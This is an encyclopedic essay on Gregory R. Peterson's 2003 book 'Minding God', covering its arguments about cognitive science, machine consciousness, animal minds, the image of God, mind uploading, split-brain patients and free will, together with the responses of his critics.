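# Gregory R. Peterson's "Minding God" (2003) on theology, cognitive science and artificial minds

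## The book and its case for bringing cognitive science into theology

*Minding God: Theology and the Cognitive Sciences* (2003), by Gregory R. Peterson, is a work of Christian theology about the sciences of the mind. Peterson argues that research in artificial intelligence, neuroscience, psychology, linguistics and animal behavior should change what theologians say about human beings and God. Fortress Press of Minneapolis published the 252-page book in its series Theology and the Sciences. The copyright date is 2003, though the trade catalogue Bookwire gives November 2002 as the publication date.

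Peterson was teaching at Thiel College in Pennsylvania shortly before *Minding God* came out, and by 2004 he was associate professor of philosophy and religion at South Dakota State University. In *Minding Minding God*, his reply to two critics, Peterson (2004) explained that he wanted the book to be useful to a broad audience. One of those critics, his South Dakota State colleague Dennis Bielfeldt (2004), praised the book in *Three Questions about Minding God* as an introduction for general readers and expected teachers to use it widely in undergraduate and graduate courses on religion and science. He also called it a "mosaic of suggestions", because Peterson does not build a single system or a full theory of God's nature.

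The book's subjects include the unity of the self, free will, inherited sin, the problem of evil and intelligent design. Three of its chapters also appeared in adapted form in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science. The fifth chapter, on religious experience, appeared before the book as Peterson's *Mysterium Tremendum* (2002). In September 2004 the journal held a symposium on the book and published adaptations of the introduction, as *What Does Silicon Valley Have to Do with Jerusalem?* (2004), and of the fourth chapter, on the self and freedom, as *Do Split Brains Listen to Prozac?* (2004).

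### How cognitive science arose

Cognitive science is the group of disciplines that study the mind as a processor of information. In *Cognitive Science*, a classroom primer, Peterson (1997) traced its beginnings to advances in logic and mathematics. Alan Turing described an abstract machine that could carry out any calculation that follows definite rules. John von Neumann worked out how a computer could store its own program, and Claude Shannon founded the mathematical theory of information. (Peterson places all three advances in the 1930s, but von Neumann and Shannon published theirs in the 1940s.) The field also owes much to the Second World War, when neuroscientists learned from soldiers' brain injuries and the military's need for fast calculation led to ENIAC, an early computer built from vacuum tubes.

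Cognitive science is usually dated to 1956. At the Symposium on Information Theory that year, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a mathematical proof produced by a computer, the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced his transformational grammar, and the psychologist George Miller presented evidence that people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. Also that year, Newell and Simon joined John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and others at the first conference on artificial intelligence, where they set the field's research agenda.

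For the next two decades researchers in these disciplines worked mostly apart. By the early 1980s many had noticed that they were studying the same problems in different ways, and they began holding joint conferences and writing books that combined their results. New scanning techniques then let neuroscientists observe the living brain at work. Philosophers stayed involved throughout, which is unusual in a science. Some, such as Daniel Dennett and Patricia Churchland, worked directly with scientists on how to interpret their findings. Peterson describes cognitive science as a paradigm, in the sense used by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, because researchers in several disciplines share a set of questions and model studies without merging into one field.

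According to Bielfeldt, Peterson treats the rejection of behaviorism, the school that explained conduct through stimulus and response, as the most important core commitment of cognitive science. Behaviorists either denied that inner mental states exist or declined to discuss them. Cognitive scientists speak freely of plans, doubts, hopes and inner representations, and they hold that good research must refer, at least provisionally, to what goes on inside the mind. They kept the behaviorists' demand for testable hypotheses but brought back introspection, with a caution that Peterson takes from Dennett: people who look inward are authorities on what seems to be happening in their minds, but they may be wrong about what is happening.

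### The computer comparison and three views of the mind

Cognitive scientists took much of their vocabulary from the computer. A logic gate in a computer is either on or off, and a program is a way of organizing many such gates. A neuron, the basic cell of the brain, is likewise typically active or inactive, and certain patterns of active neurons give rise to certain mental states. This similarity led people to compare the mind to software and the brain to hardware. The philosophical form of this comparison is the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking consists of carrying out procedures on inner representations, as a program operates on data. Peterson regards the computer mainly as a limited metaphor, since neurons are not exactly like logic gates.

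Neurons, silicon chips, and wheels and gears obey the same laws of physics and have very different properties, yet all of them can store the same information. A description of the material therefore leaves something out. Peterson concludes that cognitive science is both reductionistic, because its practitioners try to explain all thinking as information processing, and holistic, because they cannot restate the information wholly in terms of physics and chemistry.

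Functionalists turn this observation into a theory that defines a mental state by what it does. Bielfeldt's example is a woman named Jill who wants a beer. Her desire is the state that leads her, when she sees a beer and nothing stops her, to pick it up and drink it. In Jill, a set of brain events plays that role, but on the functionalist view something other than a brain could play it too. Peterson calls functionalism the reigning paradigm of cognitive science, although he doubts it can account for consciousness.

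The older rival is substance dualism, the view that mind or soul is a separate, non-physical thing joined to the body. René Descartes gave this view its classic modern form in the seventeenth century, describing the soul as a thinking thing that takes up no space. Not all Christian thinkers have shared it, and Thomas Aquinas, following Aristotle, had earlier called the soul the form of the body, which ties the two much more closely together.

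Physicalists reject the separate substance and hold that everything real is physical. Many theologians who take up neuroscience prefer a milder version, nonreductive physicalism, which holds that everything is physical but that mental properties do not reduce to those that physics describes. Peterson accepts the label "physicalist" with a reservation. Physicists may yet discover new particles or whole new theories, so a list of what exists based only on today's physics seems to him a weak foundation.

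### Silicon Valley and Jerusalem

Peterson's introductory chapter opens with the chess champion Garry Kasparov's loss of a game to the computer Deep Blue in 1996. It also adapts a question from the Christian writer Tertullian, who asked around the year 200 what Athens had to do with Jerusalem. Tertullian meant that Christians, who have God's revelation, need nothing from Greek philosophy. Peterson replaces Athens with Silicon Valley. He observes that many theologians now accept a role for philosophy in theology but not for the natural sciences, because they believe scientists study the material world and theologians study the spiritual one.

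Peterson answers that Tertullian himself could not do without philosophical concepts, and neither could Karl Barth, the twentieth-century Protestant who insisted most firmly on the independence of theology. A writer who declares theology independent has to say what theology, philosophy and science are, and that takes philosophical analysis. Peterson concludes that theologians can choose how to engage with philosophy, but not whether to. He thinks the same holds for science, because theologians make claims about the world when they speak about God's relation to it.

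Peterson admits that Silicon Valley is a poor emblem for the research he has in mind, because its programmers pursue commercial aims and care little for the philosophical questions. He chose it because the desktop computer had become the main popular metaphor for the mind, and because futurists such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were promising that people would one day transfer their consciousness into machines and gain a kind of immortality. Better emblems would include the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT and the Yerkes primate laboratory in Atlanta. Yerkes matters to his case because he counts the study of animal minds as part of cognitive science, along with the study of human and artificial ones.

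### From the purpose of life to the study of human nature

Peterson's case depends heavily on how he defines theology. Its main purpose, he writes, is "to discern the meaning and purpose of life". Theologians address such questions as who I am, why I am here and how I should act by offering a worldview that gives people direction. Anyone who offers such a worldview is in effect doing theology. On this definition the ancient Stoics were theologians of a kind, and so were the followers of Marx and Nietzsche. Peterson also uses the definition to explain why American quarrels over evolution are so bitter. In his view, the two sides are arguing less about the scientific merits of natural selection than about what it implies for the meaning of life. Bielfeldt objects that so broad a definition comes close to assuming from the start that cognitive science is relevant.

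Although theologians' official subject is God, a large part of their work is theological anthropology, the account of what human beings are. Christians teach that God made people in the divine image, that people have fallen into sin and live separated from God, and that Christ's sacrifice overcomes the separation. Each of these teachings includes a claim about human nature.

Peterson divides theological claims about people into two groups. Metaphysical claims concern what people are and where they come from, including what the soul is, whether the will is free, and what it means to bear God's image. Soteriological claims concern what people need to be saved from and how. He believes that findings in cognitive science bear on both. Research on the brain affects what theologians can say about the unity of the person, and research on emotion and mental health affects what they can say about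 how people change.

He also thinks theologians have competitors on the second group. Popular books on emotional intelligence, and the self-help market around them, offer what he calls a secular soteriology, while Kurzweil and Moravec offer a technological paradise. Peterson agrees that theologians can fairly complain that these writers move from science into religion without saying so, but he thinks this complaint misses the larger point that theologians should not discuss such matters in isolation from the research.

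Human uniqueness illustrates how the argument is meant to work. Theologians have often explained the image of God by some ability, such as reason or language, that they thought only humans had. In his 1997 primer, Peterson challenged this view with work from the 1970s in which chimpanzees learned to count, sort objects and recognize sameness and difference. Later researchers taught apes to use hundreds of symbols to make requests and announce plans, and reported that the apes understood at least several hundred words of spoken English. Linguists have disputed how much of this amounts to language, but the case also draws on chimpanzees' social behavior, such as forming alliances, making peace and returning favors. These findings rule out one version of the doctrine but leave several others open, and Peterson concluded that theologians should stop claiming that humans are absolutely unique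 and work out how they are relatively unique.

### The retreat into subjectivity

Theologians who want to avoid science have long been able to grant scientists the physical world and place religion in the inner life of the human subject. Peterson traces this move to Immanuel Kant, who approached religion through the moral reasoning of a subject that stands outside the world of physical causes. Soon after, Friedrich Schleiermacher based religion on the feeling of absolute dependence. The physics of their day did not address moral reasoning or religious feeling, so religion seemed safe from science. Peterson finds the same emphasis on the subject in Søren Kierkegaard, Barth and the existentialist theologian Rudolf Bultmann.

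Peterson argues that theologians can no longer treat the human subject as a refuge from science, because cognitive scientists study it too. Much of what the subject does clearly arises from processes in the brain. Biology makes it possible for people to reason about morality as Kant did or feel as deeply as Schleiermacher. Theologians may still have something of their own to add about the human subject, but they can't speak as if scientists had nothing to contribute.

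A follower of Kant could accept all this and give up little. The fact that a brain makes moral reasoning possible does not settle whether a given piece of moral reasoning is sound. Kant's subject was a condition for having any experience at all, so a researcher could not expect to find it in a scan. The argument is stronger against Schleiermacher, because people can study feelings.

In his chapter on religious experience, Peterson discusses a study in which M. Kasamatsu and T. Hirai recorded the brain waves of 23 Zen disciples during meditation and found four successive stages. The first was marked by alpha waves, which accompany relaxation and inward attention. The last was marked by theta waves, which usually accompany drowsiness or hypnosis, and only people who had meditated for more than twenty years reached it. Their Zen master could tell which stage each disciple had reached without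 seeing the recordings. Peterson uses the study against scholars such as Wayne Proudfoot and Steven Katz, who hold that religious experiences get all their content from culture. He does not take it as proof of Buddhist claims about enlightenment, or as proof that enlightenment is only a brain state. The study is weaker evidence against Proudfoot and Katz than he suggests, since twenty years of Zen training is itself a cultural practice, but it does support his more general claim that the inner life of religious people can be measured.

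### Poetic and scientific theology

Peterson places theologies along a scale from poetic to scientific, and not every theologian makes claims that a scientist could contradict. Writers near the poetic end use symbol and metaphor, hoping to open readers to new experiences. Those near the scientific end use "God" to refer to a particular being or reality, define their terms, and try to build an explanatory system. Some combine the two approaches. Paul Tillich, for example, called God the ground of being, which sounds like a definition, but he also warned that religious language is symbolic.

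"Scientific" here means rational inquiry in the broadest sense, so Aquinas, who argued from philosophical premises to the existence of God, counts as a scientific theologian. Some modern authors have wanted theology to resemble science more closely. Wolfhart Pannenberg defended theology as a science of God that could follow the scientific method as Karl Popper and others described it. Nancey Murphy drew on the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who saw scientists as working within rival research programs, each with a set of central claims. She proposed that theologians judge their own programs in the same way, by how well the evidence confirms them compared with their rivals.

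Peterson believes that cognitive science matters along the whole scale, but he writes mainly for theologians at the scientific end. They make the most specific claims and so have the most to lose. Their claims also have practical effects. A position on human uniqueness, for example, implies a position on how to treat other animals. He concedes that such theologians often claim too much, and that history is full of theological systems that nobody now defends.

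### Cognitive science as a lens

Peterson compares cognitive science to a lens that helps theologians see what they might otherwise have missed. In a passage that Bielfeldt quotes from page 21, he writes that cognitive science "does not dictate the content of theology" but gives insight for "getting the theology right". He wants to avoid both reducing theology to cognitive science and setting the two in open conflict. A theologian who uses cognitive science this way still works on inherited doctrines, such as original sin or the image of God, and still has to argue for one reading of them over another. The research may suggest a reading that nobody had considered, or give a reason to prefer one that the tradition had neglected.

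The image of a lens suggests a weaker role for the research than Peterson describes elsewhere in the same chapter. A lens doesn't remove any options, but he allows that findings about the mind can "strongly influence and even limit" a theologian's choices, and his 1997 treatment of human uniqueness used them that way. Bielfeldt presses this difficulty with the image of a hammer, and Peterson replies that the research sets constraints within which theologians argue.

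## Whether machines could think or be conscious

In 1996 Deep Blue could examine millions of chess positions per second. Kasparov lost one game to it but won the match, then lost a rematch the following year. Because chess had long symbolized the height of human intellect, the press treated the contest as a defense of human dignity. Peterson likens Kasparov to John Henry, the railroad worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill.

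Skeptics pointed out that Deep Blue worked mostly by searching ahead through possible moves and could do nothing except play chess. It could not see the board or move the pieces, let alone read a book or order food in a restaurant. In their view, the match mainly confirmed that computers are very good at narrow problems that are fairly easy to calculate, and that people can learn little from chess about what makes them human. Some went further and concluded that computers have no minds. Peterson calls many of these observations accurate but does not specify which.

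Peterson is interested in the comfort people took from the thought that if a machine had to check millions of positions a second to beat a person at chess, the human mind must be very special. He takes this relief as a sign of how fragile the human ego is and how much importance people place on their mental abilities. He remarks that wings make birds different, but nobody thinks wings make them special. In one familiar history of science, Copernicus took away humanity's place at the center, Darwin took away its special creation, and the computer now takes away the special status of its mind. Peterson prefers a history in which research on the mind redefines human significance and people turn out to be social beings who are more than the sum of their parts.

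The comfort was also poorly founded. Even if Deep Blue didn't think, that doesn't show whether a different machine could, because the answer depends on what thinking is.

### The case for the computational theory

Vision provides some of the best evidence for the computational theory of mind. Neuroscientists can trace many of the steps by which the brain builds up a visual field, and the brain areas responsible for them. Memory also supports the theory, because very different materials can store the same information. If remembering is only storing information and using it in the right way, then a machine that does both remembers, whatever it is made of. Cognitive scientists have extended this reasoning to learning, language and decision making.

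The theory also does well against substance dualism, its older rival. Dualists traditionally made the soul the seat of emotion, reason and language, but core aspects of all three depend on particular areas or activities of the brain. Peterson pointed out in 1997 that dualists also have trouble explaining why the brain should contain a module for recognizing faces. The only role left for the soul is to house consciousness.

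Peterson accepts much of this case. He writes that cognitive science can explain "most, if not all, the functions of mind" naturalistically (p. 71, quoted in Spezio 2004). In *Freedom in the Body*, Spezio, a neuroscience researcher and Presbyterian minister who was the other critic in the 2004 symposium, finds this too generous to cognitive science. He replies that most senior neuroscientists would say they have barely begun to explain these functions, and that they have no general theory of how the brain produces thought and behavior.

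The computational theory does not restrict thinking to brains, but according to Drozdek (2004), in *Book Reviews*, Peterson describes artificial intelligence research in his sixth chapter and is not yet ready to call machines intelligent. In his articles, Peterson gives two reasons to think the theory is incomplete, one based on brain chemistry and the other on consciousness.

### Brain chemistry

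When a typical neuron fires, it releases neurotransmitters, chemicals that bind to receptors on a neighboring neuron and cause it to fire. The first neuron then usually reabsorbs them. The brain has more than forty kinds of neurotransmitter, and not all neurons respond to them equally. Some neurotransmitters encourage or inhibit signals instead of carrying them. Only certain sites in the brain produce them, so the supply affects how quickly and in what way neurons fire.

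Peterson argues that computers have no counterpart to the brain's neurotransmitter system. A neuron may resemble a logic gate in that it is either on or off, but neurotransmitters also connect it to the state of the whole organism. Exercise, for example, can release endorphins, which change how neurons fire and can lift a runner's mood. The mood then affects the release of further chemicals. Early cognitive scientists missed much of this because they studied rational thought and left emotion out.

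The argument from chemistry is a good one against treating the brain as a large set of switches. It is weaker against the computational theory as a whole, because a programmer can represent the level of a chemical as a variable that changes the behavior of many simulated neurons at once. Peterson had noted in 1997 that there can be more than one type of information processing. He could reply that a simulated endorphin makes nobody feel better, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. But a simulated calculation is still a calculation, and the argument does not establish whether feelings are more like storms or calculations in this respect.

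### Consciousness and deep physicalism

In 1997 Peterson described consciousness as the remaining obstacle to the computational approach. Critics of that approach had attributed consciousness to an immortal soul, to quantum mechanics or to some principle not yet known. Others, including Dennett, the psychologist Bernard Baars and the biologist Francis Crick, had proposed computational theories of consciousness. Baars suggested that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once.

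Peterson doubts that any functionalist account will be enough, though in his articles he states this doubt more than he argues for it. Bielfeldt's example of Jill and her beer illustrates the problem. A functionalist can say what causes Jill's desire and what it leads her to do, but this seems to leave out what the desire feels like to her. Dennett would answer that once scientists have explained everything Jill does and says, including her conviction that she has an inner feeling, nothing is left to explain. Peterson cannot accept that answer because he treats conscious experience as a fact that a theory must account for. In his 2004 reply, he also cites his resistance to functionalism as a case where theologians have grounds to resist the direction of the data, at least for a time.

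Spezio reports that Peterson finds "no credible evidence" that quantum indeterminacy plays a part in cognition. Peterson points to decoherence, in which a system loses its distinctive quantum behavior through contact with its surroundings. Spezio agrees, citing estimates that decoherence in the brain takes between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, so the quantum effects would vanish long before the impulse ended.

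Peterson therefore adopts "a prudent agnosticism about the ultimate nature of consciousness", which he recommends to anyone outside scientific research, but he calls the evidence that consciousness emerges naturally through biological development nearly incontrovertible (p. 71). Spezio objects that philosophers and meditation experts already contribute to research on consciousness, and he takes Peterson to be telling outsiders to stay out of the conversation. That reading is too strong, since a person can contribute to a discussion without claiming to know how it will end.

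Peterson calls the wider position deep physicalism, and in his reply to the critics he defines it by three commitments. First, a deep physicalist expects scientific explanation, broadly understood, to extend to the mind, whereas supernatural dualists typically set strong limits on scientific inquiry. Second, a deep physicalist accepts data that resist explanation and does not force complex phenomena into existing scientific categories. Third, a deep physicalist holds that significant principles remain undiscovered. By contrast, Peterson calls nonreductive physicalism shallow because its supporters assume that the basic list of what exists is essentially complete.

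In *Minding God*, Peterson distinguished open-system from closed-system emergence. He explained in *Dancing with Karl Peters* (2005) that in open-system emergence, a whole has properties beyond those of its parts, and scientists also admit that their description of the parts is incomplete. Someone who holds this view can say that consciousness arises from the physical brain while accepting that present science cannot explain how.

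Peterson's deep physicalism faces an objection he raises against other physicalists, that physicalism is almost empty if it means believing in whatever physicists may discover. His own view is committed to undiscovered principles, so its content is just as open. He anticipates and rejects the charge that this is not really physicalism, but admits that the position needs more work. Deep physicalism is perhaps better understood as advice on how to study consciousness than as a theory of what consciousness is.

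### A machine that behaves exactly like a person

Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine able to pass for a person in written conversation should count as thinking. The philosopher John Searle replied in 1980 by imagining a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook. By matching symbols according to the rules, the man sends out sensible answers to questions written in Chinese without understanding the questions or the answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Peterson lists Turing's paper in the references of his 1997 primer, but he does not discuss the test or Searle's reply there or in the two chapters adapted for the 2004 symposium.

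One can still infer from his position that such a machine could be conscious but need not be, although he does not say this in those articles. A functionalist would say that the machine is conscious if its inner states play the same roles as a person's. Matching behavior alone would not settle this, because two systems can behave alike and work differently inside. A substance dualist would say that it is not conscious unless it has a soul. A deep physicalist cannot yet say, because the answer depends on a principle that nobody has found. The machine might be conscious if consciousness depends on how a system is organized, but it might not be if consciousness depends on some property of living tissue.

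In the chapter on the self, Peterson writes that people are conscious because beings as complex as they are need to be, and that consciousness helped their ancestors survive. This gives some support to the idea of machine consciousness, because if people need consciousness to do what they do, a machine that does everything a person does might need it too. But evolution may have produced only one of several ways to do these things, and engineers might find another that involves no experience.

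Peterson's examples of what machines cannot do are out of date. In 1997 he wrote that the founders' goal of a thinking machine looked increasingly out of reach, and that computers and robots did not seem even remotely capable of the things people regard as signs of their humanity. Programmers struggled to give computers everyday knowledge, such as how to order a meal or whether the word "blue" means a color or a mood. AI systems in 2026 handle both easily, hold conversations on almost any subject and prove new theorems. Peterson was right, however, to single out neural networks, which learn from experience instead of following programmed rules, as a source of new progress. His agnosticism about consciousness is still reasonable, because researchers disagree about which theory of consciousness is correct and have no accepted test for it in machines. A language model's statements about its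 own experience are weak evidence either way, because it learned to write from text in which people describe theirs.

### Why animals matter more than computers

In 1997 Peterson described artificial intelligence as a continuous thought experiment that pushes theologians and philosophers to say more clearly what they mean by being human. Animals presented a more immediate challenge because they already existed and were intelligent. Besides the work with chimpanzees, he cited research on vervet monkeys, African gray parrots, dolphins and sea lions. Great apes can recognize themselves in a mirror and may be able to recognize deceit in others. He asked whether people who grant animals some reason and language can also deny them consciousness.

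Peterson applied the same thinking to morality. Groups of bonobos, close relatives of the chimpanzee, may censure a male for unwanted sexual advances. Animals cannot formulate principles of good and evil, but he thought some act on such principles at a very basic level. He therefore called people relatively rather than absolutely unique, meaning that they are on a continuum with other animals. Wesley Wildman later suggested that "distinctiveness" is a better word than "uniqueness" for what scientists can show, since they assume from the start that humans and other animals are continuous.

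Drozdek objects to how the book handles animal consciousness. Peterson puts the burden of proof on those who deny it (page 128), yet he admits that proving it is "exceedingly difficult" (page 136). Drozdek calls placing the burden there convenient, but it is more defensible than he allows. People share ancestors and much of their nervous system with other mammals, and each person knows from their own case that one such nervous system produces experience. Nobody has this reason to think a computer is conscious, so Peterson has grounds for treating a chimpanzee and a talking machine differently, even if the machine talks far better.

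Progress in computing has nevertheless weakened his ranking. The AI systems of 2026 are a greater challenge to human uniqueness than any ape in language and abstract reasoning, the abilities that theologians most often claimed for humans alone. Animals are still the greater challenge in emotion, social life and anything else that depends on having a living body.

### The image of God

In *The Evolution of Consciousness and the Theology of Nature*, Peterson (1999) used the phrase *locus humanus* for the one mental trait that supposedly separates people from animals. He suggested that nature itself is in God's image, with humankind as one part of it, instead of looking for another such trait to explain the image of God.

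Drozdek reports that Peterson moves from the belief that humans are made in God's image to the view that all of creation reflects God's basic character (p. 147). Drozdek objects that this only dilutes the doctrine. He has a point, because theologians have used the image of God to explain what is particular about human beings, and a trait shared with everything else cannot explain that.

Peterson (2008), in *Uniqueness, the Image of God, and the Problem of Method*, defended a more moderate version. He was responding to *Alone in the World?* (2006), in which the theologian Wentzel van Huyssteen argued that symbolic thought sets modern humans sharply apart, citing cave art from about 40,000 years ago. Peterson agreed that symbolic thought was a major transition. But chimpanzees, wolves and perhaps dolphins have complex social lives and may have some symbolic communication, and early human ancestors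 may have had similar abilities. He asked how the image of God could then be something modern humans have and every other creature lacks entirely. He added that claims about human uniqueness may also be claims about artificial intelligence or alien life, which van Huyssteen had not explored.

Whether a machine could bear the image of God depends on what that image is. Van Huyssteen drew on biblical scholars who connect it with human bodily form and with the role of God's representative on earth. Peterson objected that connecting it with bodily form seems to give God a humanlike body. He also asked whether a representative of God would need the reason and capacity for relationships that later theologians had emphasized. No computer program qualifies if bodily form is essential, but a sufficiently capable machine might if the image consists in carrying out a responsibility on God's behalf,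 though Peterson does not say so. In *Primates, Hominids, and Humans*, van Huyssteen answered his critics with an account of human uniqueness that emphasizes the body.

Computer scientists face a related choice when they decide which human qualities to reproduce. Herzfeld, in *Creating in Our Own Image*, found that twentieth-century interpretations of the image of God closely parallel researchers' approaches to artificial intelligence. Bjork, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Soul*, examined biblical teaching on the soul, human worth and the image of God and concluded that Christian theology does not depend on the claim that artificial intelligence must be limited. Peterson's idea of relative uniqueness fits this conclusion, since a theologian who no longer relies on a single exclusively human ability loses little if a machine acquires it.

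### Kurzweil, Moravec and technological salvation

Peterson considers the technological paradise of Kurzweil and Moravec a doctrine of salvation because it includes both something to escape (the mortal body) and a way to escape it (downloading the mind onto a computer network). He argues that it also rests on an unstated assumption that advances in computing will lead to a complete understanding of the human mind and spirit. He says this assumption leads easily to the claim that people are nothing but sophisticated computers.

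Prudent agnosticism gives Peterson a strong reply to the idea of downloading minds, although he does not spell it out in the introductory chapter. Someone who tries to download a mind without knowing what makes the original conscious risks producing a copy that speaks and remembers like the dead person but experiences nothing. Brain chemistry makes the task harder, because a copy of the connections between neurons would leave out much of what ties a person's thoughts to the state of the body. Downloading may still be possible, but faster computers alone would not enable anyone to tell whether it had worked.

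Peterson does not dismiss the longing for immortality behind the idea of downloading a mind into a computer. In *Dancing with Karl Peters*, he argues that people need something to hope for, and he asks whether they can and should hope for even a merely physical immortality. But he notes that, according to current science, the earth will eventually burn and the universe will probably freeze. A downloaded mind would still need energy and working parts, so it could live for a very long time but not forever.

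Drozdek reports that Peterson ends the book by criticizing immortality by download, saying that cognitive science cannot tell us about existence in other realities, and placing his hope in God instead. Kurzweil could fairly answer that the Christian promise has no more scientific support than his own, and that engineers can at least try to fulfill his. Peterson would not dispute the first point, since he presents his hope as faith and objects to the futurists for presenting theirs as a forecast.

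## The embodied self, the soul and free will

In his chapter on the self and freedom, Peterson holds that the self emerges from the interaction of mind, brain, body and environment, and that whatever freedom people have depends on the same interaction. He uses evidence from damaged and divided brains to argue against the view that a person could leave the body behind and still be the same person. Anyone who hopes to download a mind assumes this is possible, and many Christians have assumed the same about the soul.

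This matters to theologians because they usually treat a person as a single agent. Augustine described in his *Confessions* the conflicting desires he had before his conversion, but he held that they belonged to one man, who was responsible for both the good and the bad he did. As Peterson noted in 1997, the Christian teaching that people answer for past sins and need God's mercy for them also relies on this unity.

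### A self made of parts

A patient known as H.M. lost the ability to form new memories of facts and events after surgeons removed part of his brain to treat his epilepsy. Whenever he asked about his uncle, he learned again that the uncle had died and grieved as if for the first time. His intelligence did not decline, and he could still learn physical skills, though he never remembered practicing them. Peterson asks whether H.M. learned these skills or only his body did.

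Other injuries separate what people can do from what they are aware of. Patients with blindsight have damage to the visual part of the brain and insist that they see nothing in one part of their visual field, but when researchers ask them to guess whether a square or a circle is there, they do better than chance. After a stroke in the right hemisphere, some patients eat only from the right half of the plate and deny that their left arm is paralyzed.

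Dualists have compared the soul to the captain of a ship. Peterson prefers to compare the self to a surfer, who can steer only by responding to the water. He adds that even this comparison is misleading, because a surfer is separate from the sea, whereas the self consists partly of brain processes that the person knows nothing about. Dennett comes close to saying that the self is a fiction. Peterson calls it a construct but considers it real, just as a house is real even though it was constructed.

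### Split-brain patients

In the 1940s surgeons began treating severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibers that joins the two halves of the brain. The patients mostly lived normally afterward. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga then devised tests that sent information to one hemisphere at a time. The patient stared at a central point, and anything shown to one side of it reached the opposite hemisphere. The left hemisphere usually controls speech and the right hand, and the right hemisphere controls the left hand.

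In 1972 Sperry and two colleagues flashed composite faces to patients, such as one with half of a man's face on the left and half of a woman's on the right. According to Peterson, patients who answered aloud said they had seen a woman and described her whole face, although they had been shown only half of it. When they pointed with the left hand, they chose the man.

In another test, researchers flashed the command "Laugh" to the right hemisphere. The patient laughed and, when asked why, joked about the researchers who came every month to test people, saying "what a way to make a living!" The command had not reached the hemisphere that controls speech, so the patient supplied a reason that fitted the laughter. Psychologists call this kind of sincere but made-up explanation confabulation.

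Some philosophers conclude that split-brain surgery turns one person into two. The neuroscientist John Eccles, a dualist, held that the conscious self is located in the left hemisphere and that the right is an automaton. Peterson does not choose between these views. He points out that only a minority of patients responded at all when information went to the right hemisphere alone, and that the hemispheres remained connected through the brain stem and other areas.

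Later research has supported his caution. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, reviewed decades of tests and concluded that the operation largely divides perception but leaves the control of action partly unified. Patients can use either hand to report that something has appeared, and where, anywhere in the visual field. The review also corrects the usual account of the composite faces by showing that responses depended on the task rather than the hand used. Patients who had to name the face mostly went by the half on the right, and patients who had to match it to a picture mostly went by the half on the left. The twelve reviewers, who disagreed on much else, agreed that the evidence does not establish whether such a patient has one consciousness or two.

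Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, have since defended the older picture. They tested three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. One woman located a touch using the same hand in all 26 trials, but showed the matching spot on the other hand in only 4 of 30. When she held an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing. A fourth patient, who still had about a centimeter of the corpus callosum at the back, showed no sign of division on any test six years after surgery. The trials were few and measured behavior, so they do not settle how many conscious subjects there are in one patient. They do support Peterson's main point, since a person's ability to act as a unified person can depend on about a centimeter of nerve fiber.

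### Emotion and the card game

When a student claims to be completely free, Peterson sometimes orders the student to be happy or to fall in love, which no student can do on command. People have little direct control over their emotions, although they care about them more than almost anything else. Research by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio suggests that people also need emotions to make good decisions.

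Damasio studied patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They scored normally on intelligence tests and could explain which of several actions was socially acceptable. But they had lost most of their emotional attachments and managed their own lives badly. Peterson wrote in 1997 that it was nearly impossible to agree on an appointment with them, because they could not stop weighing the alternatives.

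In the experiment, these patients and healthy people drew cards from four decks. Each card won or lost play money, and the players had to find out for themselves which decks paid better on average. Sensors on the skin recorded their emotional arousal. The healthy players soon preferred the better decks and developed a learned emotional response to drawing from the worst ones. The patients reacted to each win or loss but never developed the learned response, and they quickly ran into debt.

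Damasio concluded that reasoning can't guide action unless bodily signals, which he called somatic markers, tag some options as good and others as bad. The experiment alone doesn't prove this, because the same injury could have caused the missing response and the poor choices separately. But it is good evidence against the older idea that emotion only interferes with reason, and Peterson uses it mainly for that purpose.

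### Libet's experiment

Benjamin Libet's work seems to threaten free will more directly. He asked people to watch a clock, flex a finger whenever they liked, and note when they decided to move. He also recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain before a voluntary movement. People placed their decision about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but the readiness potential had begun about 350 milliseconds before the reported decision. Many readers concluded that the brain had already decided and that the conscious decision did nothing.

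Libet himself did not go that far. He thought that people could still consciously veto an action that had begun unconsciously, as *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* recounts. Peterson answers the experiment with a point from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. Before the recording started, the subjects had listened to the instructions, understood them and agreed to take part, presumably all consciously. *The performance of mind*, a 2026 article, makes nearly the same argument, that the subjects' awareness of the exact timing came late, not their decision to move. This argument leaves a role for conscious planning, but it doesn't show that the planning was free of prior causes, since the instructions were one.

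Scientists have also come to doubt that the readiness potential records a decision. *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (2018) describes brain activity as drifting up and down at random, with each moment resembling the last, until it crosses a threshold and the person moves. Researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Because an upward drift tends to come before each crossing, the average shows a smooth rise, even if nobody had decided to move when the rise began. *Probing for intentions* (2025) also found that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move.

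If this account is right, Libet's result is no longer good evidence that the brain decides before the person consciously does. But the account does not give the conscious decision a larger causal role. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* asks what the decision to move now could contribute if chance determines when the threshold is crossed.

### The soul and salvation

Peterson calls the idea that the soul is like a ship's captain exceedingly unlikely. He writes that the human spirit, however one defines it, emerges from the activities of the mind and brain, which are closely tied to the body. This rules out a soul that does a person's thinking and feeling on its own and could continue unchanged without a brain. A dualist can answer that brain damage hampers the soul as a broken piano hampers a pianist. That answer works fairly well for paralysis but less well for Damasio's patients, who seem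 to have lost their attachments themselves, not just the means to express them.

Peterson also rejects dualism for moral reasons. According to Spezio, who agrees with him here, Peterson objects to how Christian dualists exalt the mind at the expense of the body and the rest of nature. Peterson had earlier pointed out that the church's historic doctrine is the resurrection of the dead, although Christians have often slipped into contrasting the spiritual with the physical. A theologian can therefore give up the separable soul and keep the hope of life after death. But without a soul that survives, it is harder to say what would make the resurrected person the same person and not a copy, a problem that downloading a mind also raises.

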